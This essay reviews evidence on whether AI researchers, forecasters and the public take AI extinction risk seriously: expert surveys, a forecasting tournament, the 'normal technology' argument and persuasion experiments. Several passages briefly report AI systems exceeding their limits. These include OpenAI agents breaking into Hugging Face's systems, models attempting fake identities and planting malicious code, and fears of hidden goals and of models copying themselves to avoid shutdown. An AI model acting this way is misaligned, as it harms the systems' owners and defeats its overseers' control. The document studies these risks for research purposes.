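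None of this measures how many people have worked through one of these arguments and still accept its conclusion. To find out, a researcher would have to ask respondents for their reasons, present the best objections, and ask again some months later. It would also help to ask how people would feel if humanity ended without any deaths, because Finneron-Burns and Frick disagree about that case, whereas both would want to stop an AI that was about to kill everyone.

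## What AI researchers and forecasters believe, and whether they have examined the arguments

Some people have spent weeks studying the arguments that AI will end humanity and still doubt that it will. But many AI researchers don't know the basic vocabulary of the subject, so their doubts may come from never having looked into it. Surveys of experts can help distinguish these two kinds of doubt, although an expert at building AI is not necessarily an expert on its dangers.

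### What AI researchers answered in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The survey team emailed people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and offered them $50 for taking part. Of those they reached, 2,778 people (15 per cent) replied. The team asked about extinction in three ways, and nobody saw more than one version.

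| What respondents estimated | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. All three versions also count futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower.

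The answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The analysts in Yudkowsky's example made the same kind of mistake about a Soviet invasion of Poland. By contrast, adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5 per cent.

Estimates of timing varied even more with the wording. Respondents expected machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. The 50% date for such machines was 17 years away when respondents named the year themselves, but 34 years away when it was inferred from the probabilities they gave for set years.

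Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer. The median probability given for extinction stayed at 5 per cent on one question and 10 per cent on the other. A researcher could reasonably bring the date forward without raising the probability of extinction, since AI may be equally dangerous whenever it arrives. But the medians would also stay the same if many respondents wrote down a small round number for a frightening possibility.

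The survey's results also depend on who replied. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on AI risk, paid for the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the profession's fears. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the chance below 10 per cent, the share among all those invited would be only about 6 per cent. That is very unlikely, because the invitations described the subject vaguely, and Grace and colleagues found no signs of a large bias when they looked.

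### What they name unprompted

Researchers, like voters, rarely mention extinction unless asked about it. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In the same survey, 54 per cent expected AI to bring more benefits than risks and 9 per cent expected more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025).

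In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, one of the team, answers that the survey "suggests not". This goes too far, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also points out that only 4 per cent of the people the London team contacted replied, though AI Impacts has an interest in showing that its own survey is better.

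The 2023 survey found a similar gap between taking the problem seriously and putting it first. After reading a short account of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But although respondents had just read the argument and could hardly have overlooked it, they did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on today than others in AI.

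Newer surveys suggest that experts have become more worried, although their questions are about other things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Somebody could therefore agree with all these estimates and still think extinction almost impossible.

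In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differ, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that opinion has changed.

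### Have the doubters met the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a link between researchers' doubts about the risk and what they knew about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 replied.

One question was about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do better if nobody switched them off. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of the term or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name.

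People who knew the terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. But some of the people who knew the term were safety researchers, who study the danger for a living. By a rough count, 26 respondents knew the term and 4 of them agreed. If 8 of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those 8 agreed, then 4 of the other 18 did, or 22 per cent. That is still well below 41 per cent, but 18 people is a small sample.

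People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief, which leaves much of the disagreement unexplained.

A vocabulary test can also miss people who know an idea by another name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 per cent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term describes. Researchers also specialise, and many don't know terms from neighbouring specialisms. For example, 41 per cent were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a textbook topic in machine learning.

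Many of the doubters had reasons. Forty-two per cent of respondents thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 37 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own. But 77 per cent, including at least some of the 43 per cent who called catastrophic risks overstated, said that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks.

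Field suggests that the doubt may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Part of the survey tested this by giving each participant one of four short passages at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Perhaps less than five minutes of reading wasn't enough, or the arguments didn't persuade people. One reader objected that extending a trend line proves nothing, because the same reasoning about computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

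### Does study cause concern, or concern cause study?

Researchers, like the public, may read about the dangers of AI because they are already worried about them. Field's survey may also have attracted people who were already interested in safety.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues also cannot show whether thinking about the subject makes people more worried. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it only a little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related question, that worried people may choose to think about it more. But even if thinking caused the whole difference, it would have raised the median by only 4 percentage points, so on these figures most researchers who gave the subject more thought would still consider extinction unlikely.

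Each side also suspects that the other doesn't know the relevant research. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Field thinks that much of the doubt about the danger comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The way to test Field's explanation is to recruit people who doubt the danger, give them time to study it, and see whether they change their minds.

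### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It rewarded participants both for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so they had an incentive to persuade each other. The two groups still finished far apart. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

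In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were experts who worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

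| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that, by 2100, AI outthinks humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

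At the end, the worried experts still gave a probability more than 160 times as high as the sceptics did. Most of the small change in estimates came from the worried side, and not much of it was due to the sceptics' arguments. Six worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI.

The two sides could summarise each other's views well, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to a failure to understand the arguments. Both expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

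These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried experts also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

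Much of the gap concerned timing, since the two sides nearly agreed on a thousand-year timescale. Existential catastrophe was also defined narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for a million years. A future in which AI runs everything and people live comfortably would not count, although it might count as "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts surveys. The narrower definition may partly explain why the sceptics' figure was 0.12 per cent and the researchers' was 5 per cent.

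The sceptics' doubt looks like a considered judgement, because they gave reasons for it and kept it after seeing new information and doing a median of 80 hours of work. That doesn't make it correct, since the worried experts also kept their view, and the two groups cannot both be right. Twenty-two people is also a small sample, and superforecasters may be unusually reluctant to predict anything dramatic. But the result does show that a person can study the case for alarm at length and remain unconvinced.

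People who doubt the danger may still have reason to take it seriously. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the right policy would be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. Many regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

### How the forecasts have fared

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of AI models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent,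 and experts 24.6 per cent.

This counts against the sceptics' assumption that change is usually slow. But all four questions depended on how fast the same kind of AI improved, so the errors on them are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Across all the questions, including those on energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. Accuracy so far therefore gives little guidance on whom to believe about 2100.

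The 2023 participants had looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a typical disagreement of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

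The sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. Something similar to such a demonstration has since happened. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. These included attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. It would therefore be useful to know the sceptics' estimates in late 2026.

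### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the most detailed sceptical cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt the danger itself, unlike Thorstad, whose argument works even if the risk is high. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades while remaining under human control. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

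This slowness is part of their answer to fears of a takeover. An AI can do great harm only if it has power, and they think organisations will give it power only after it has proved reliable in less important work. An AI that followed its instructions far too literally would fail at that work long before anybody put it in charge of a power station. They also think people can control AI with methods that engineers already use, such as audits, limits on access and automatic shut-offs. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and attacks than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

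In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. Neither method works for extinction from AI, which has no past cases and no established theory. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which nobody can check for rare events. If 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will (0.99^100), so even 100 results might not distinguish a forecaster who says 1 per cent from one who says 0.01 per cent.

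Estimates in the tournament and the AI Impacts surveys vary enormously with the forecaster and the wording, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that they are unreliable. But unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. A government that refuses to use any number still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience is worth paying for whatever the odds are.

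The argument from slow adoption also has a gap, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready, even if hospitals take decades to trust AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that researchers at leading companies were asking governments to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They feared that AI systems would take over the work of building their successors, and that developers might not discover a system's hidden goals until they had given it more freedom. Such a danger could grow inside one company before the rest of the economy had changed much.

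The break-ins of 2026 also show that ordinary controls can fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that engineers have always learned from accidents, and a source told Axios that the break-in at Hugging Face made the companies rethink how to expand safely. But engineers can learn this way only if the early accidents are small.

The disagreement has narrowed in one respect. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. They agreed that AI that could do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

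### What staff at the AI companies believe

People inside the leading companies have seen models that outside researchers have not. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives speak more mildly to the press than in private.

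Others in the field backed him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. The safety researcher Samuel Marks said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would overtake them, as Fortune (2026) reports. If he is right, many people at these companies have noticed the danger, believe in it and are still building AI.

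Similar reports had appeared before Coxon resigned. In August a source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers at the AI companies.

These reports deserve some weight, because a salary and company shares give employees a reason to play down the danger. But people who already feared AI may have joined Anthropic because of its focus on safety, and colleagues influence one another. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more, or because those who take the danger most seriously are more likely to stay. A researcher who is concerned about safety may also mostly fear that criminals will use a model to break into banks, rather than expect AI to end humanity. And reporters hear mostly from employees who want to talk. An anonymous survey that asked everyone at these companies for odds, dates and reasons would show how typical the worried employees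 are.

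## What changes when the danger is brought to people's attention

If people neglect existential risk mainly because they have not noticed it, telling them about it should raise their concern a good deal, and the rise should last. Researchers have often tested the first prediction for AI but have hardly tested the second. It also matters whether they measure people's estimates of the odds, their priorities or their actions.

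### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. The audience answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys, about half of those present.

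One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven broad ranges, and the median answer moved up by one range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Expressed as midpoints, that is a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change because the ranges are so wide. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times.

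| How much people had heard about the subject before | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their views most, as we would expect if they had been overlooking something. But the groups are very small. The 60 per cent of newcomers are nine people, and the 20 per cent of self-described experts are two. If two people change their views at random, there is a one in four chance that both will move down.

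The newcomers also started with much the same estimates as everyone else, so they were already worried before they had heard much of the argument. By the end, they tended to give higher estimates than people who knew the subject well. If newcomers who read more come to estimates like those of the better-informed people, some of the increase in their estimates will fade.

This was an unusual audience, because people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, whereas AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave 5 per cent. Ninety-three per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the public would react. They could overstate the effect, because people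 who buy tickets to hear a warning may be easier to persuade, or understate it, because those people have less room to become more worried. Agreement about the global priority rose only to 96 per cent, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

There was no control group either. Even so, the event very probably caused the change in answers, since little else can have happened to the audience in an hour. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 17,000 tries. A control group at a lecture on another subject would have shown how many people change their answer just because they are asked twice, but not how many raised their estimate because they had just listened to a speaker who plainly hoped they would. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have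 affected the answers, even though the poll was anonymous.

### Smaller doses, less willing readers

People who had not sought out the subject changed their views much less. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans each read one short argument that AI threatens humanity, and estimated the danger before and after. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it.

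Some of that movement was noise. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it barely raised their estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

Information can also reduce concern. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, the argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent. The average participant had started at 24 per cent, so many may have moved towards the experts' lower figure, as one reader of the results suggested.

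Longer texts had clearer effects. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or a control group. The frightening article raised perceived risk most. Nine per cent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and only a third as many of its readers as controls called it extremely low. Because the experiment used one article for each tone, something in the writing other than fear may have made the difference.

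Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages of warnings about AI catastrophes. Afterwards, the readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their answers about losing control of AI showed no clear change, but the questions before and after were different. Before reading, they said whether AI might become harder to override, and afterwards whether humans might no longer be able to turn it off, which is a more alarming claim and so harder to agree with.

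### What people name after a warning

Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of such dangers. In answer to an open question, 500 people listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They made the list again after reading or watching one of ten articles and videos about the danger from AI, each of which was shown to 50 people. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up.

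On average, 40 per cent of participants became more aware of the danger, ranging from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven other items. The share who became more aware ranged from about 30 per cent for two Fox News items to 52 per cent for one from *The Economist*. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

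These studies had no control groups, and it is easy to name AI minutes after reading about it, so it is surprising how many people did not. More than 90 per cent of the participants in the first study had left AI off their original list, and on average 60 per cent did not add it after the reading. They could hardly have forgotten about it. Some may have copied out their earlier answer to save effort, but others had presumably noticed the danger, were not convinced, and still thought that a pandemic or an asteroid was more likely.

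### Warnings and incidents

Learning a new fact can sway people who are unmoved by warnings. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead described the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model, and catastrophe began to seem plausible to people who had dismissed it as scaremongering. Most of them had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

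One would expect this of people who had judged the danger unlikely. They already knew the idea, and several mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001* in response to the script, but they lacked evidence that anything like it could happen. However, Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood.

A story may not need to be true to move people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of messages in which the most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented, while the others came from news reports. People may respond to an individual victim and a detailed scene as much as to proof, which would make their concern a poor guide to how likely the danger is.

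### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

AlgorithmWatch and other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk. A second group's were all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third group's were all about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

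The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur among the 4,800 people in the third. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for present harm rose slightly. This is more evidence against Weber's finite pool of worry, at least for worries about the same technology.

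It does not fully answer AlgorithmWatch, whose complaint is mainly about governments. Ministers have limited time and staff, so work on extinction risk could take time away from work on discrimination even if voters worry about both.

People in all groups sensibly thought AI less likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause present harms. But they rated the *impact* of a catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. Some people may have given both a high score without thinking them equal, because a ten-point scale leaves little room above a serious problem. The ratings still look like scope insensitivity, which five headlines did little to reduce.

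### Replacing extinction with jobs and children

Other campaigners have concluded that they should mostly stop talking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues for messages about dangers closer to people's everyday lives, and offers as evidence the test in which jobs and children came first and existential risk last. In October 2025, participants compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician.

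This method ranks messages well because people can't give all of them top marks, but some theme has to come last even if every message works. The test had no control group and did not ask about people's beliefs before and after, so it cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect or that the messages about jobs led anyone to act. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

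The paper proposes using everyday worries to create demand for regulation, which would then reduce the larger risks as well. It does not claim that concern about jobs will turn into concern about extinction. The plan might produce good laws, but wanting chatbots kept away from children does not make a parent think about human extinction, and the rules that would satisfy that parent might do nothing to stop an AI company from losing control of a model.

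Engagious recommends raising jobs, children and data centres first, then the Hugging Face incident, then catastrophe. Participants in its July groups supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is good news for campaigners, but it means that support for regulating AI is poor evidence that a person fears extinction, and anyone measuring neglect of existential risk should take that into account.

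### Support, priority and action

Support for particular policies does rise after people read about the danger. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI*, which covers 300 of the Americans surveyed in April 2023, the share who wanted AI companies to pause training of their most advanced models for six months rose from 24 to 39 per cent. If the companies did not pause, 35 per cent wanted the government to make them, up from 22 per cent. People's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause also rose, by between 0.1 and 1.5 points out of 10. In Johanna's experiment, all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear, which is consistent with the research on health warnings.

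These are opinions about a policy, which people can express without giving anything up, and they don't show how people would rank AI against the price of food. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined opposition to the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, which 59 per cent of people had agreed with and 26 per cent had disagreed with. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36 per cent of opponents, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not necessarily change these opponents' minds, just as the lessons and comparisons that Coleman and colleagues tried did not change people's priorities.

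There is even less evidence that people act. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to somebody about the risks in the next six months, but the effects were small. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to real behaviour, but their article reports no result for it. In Wilson's pilot study, 52 per cent of people said that a three-minute article had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, though they may have been giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

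Internet searches show what people look up without a researcher prompting them. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the international summit on AI safety that followed it. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. If the earlier warnings had alarmed a large part of the public, more people would probably have looked the subject up, although some readers may have felt they had learned enough from the news.

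### Whether it lasts

None of these experiments on AI risk retested the same people weeks or months later. The Observatory says its second study covers only short-term effects, and Field says the same of the readings given to AI researchers. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares collected no identifying information from their respondents, so they can't easily find them again.

Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. In newer experiments on other subjects, less of the effect lasted. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people changed their attitudes after a conversation with an AI or a skilled human persuader. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of them again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 14 per cent of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment on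 giving to charity, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

If 14 per cent of the average 6.4-point rise at Harvard lasted, 0.9 points would remain; if half lasted, 3.2 points would. A survey of 89 people could easily miss either change. These estimates may be too low, because people may remember a danger they have just learned about better than an argument they have lost. They may also be too high, because Soares is a human persuader.

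Repeated news coverage seems to have more effect than a single article or talk. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys in which about 300 Americans at a time answered the open question before reading anything. The share who named AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent a year later, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026, after a summer of reports about AI systems breaking their limits.

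The respondents were different people each time, recruited online, and the Observatory warns that some of them do not take the questions seriously. But the last rise, of 10 points, is unlikely to be due to sampling error. It is the best evidence in this field that many people had not been thinking of AI as a threat to humanity and now do. Because the question mentions extinction, it cannot show how often they think about extinction. After almost four years of warnings, two-thirds of the respondents still named up to three other causes and left AI out.
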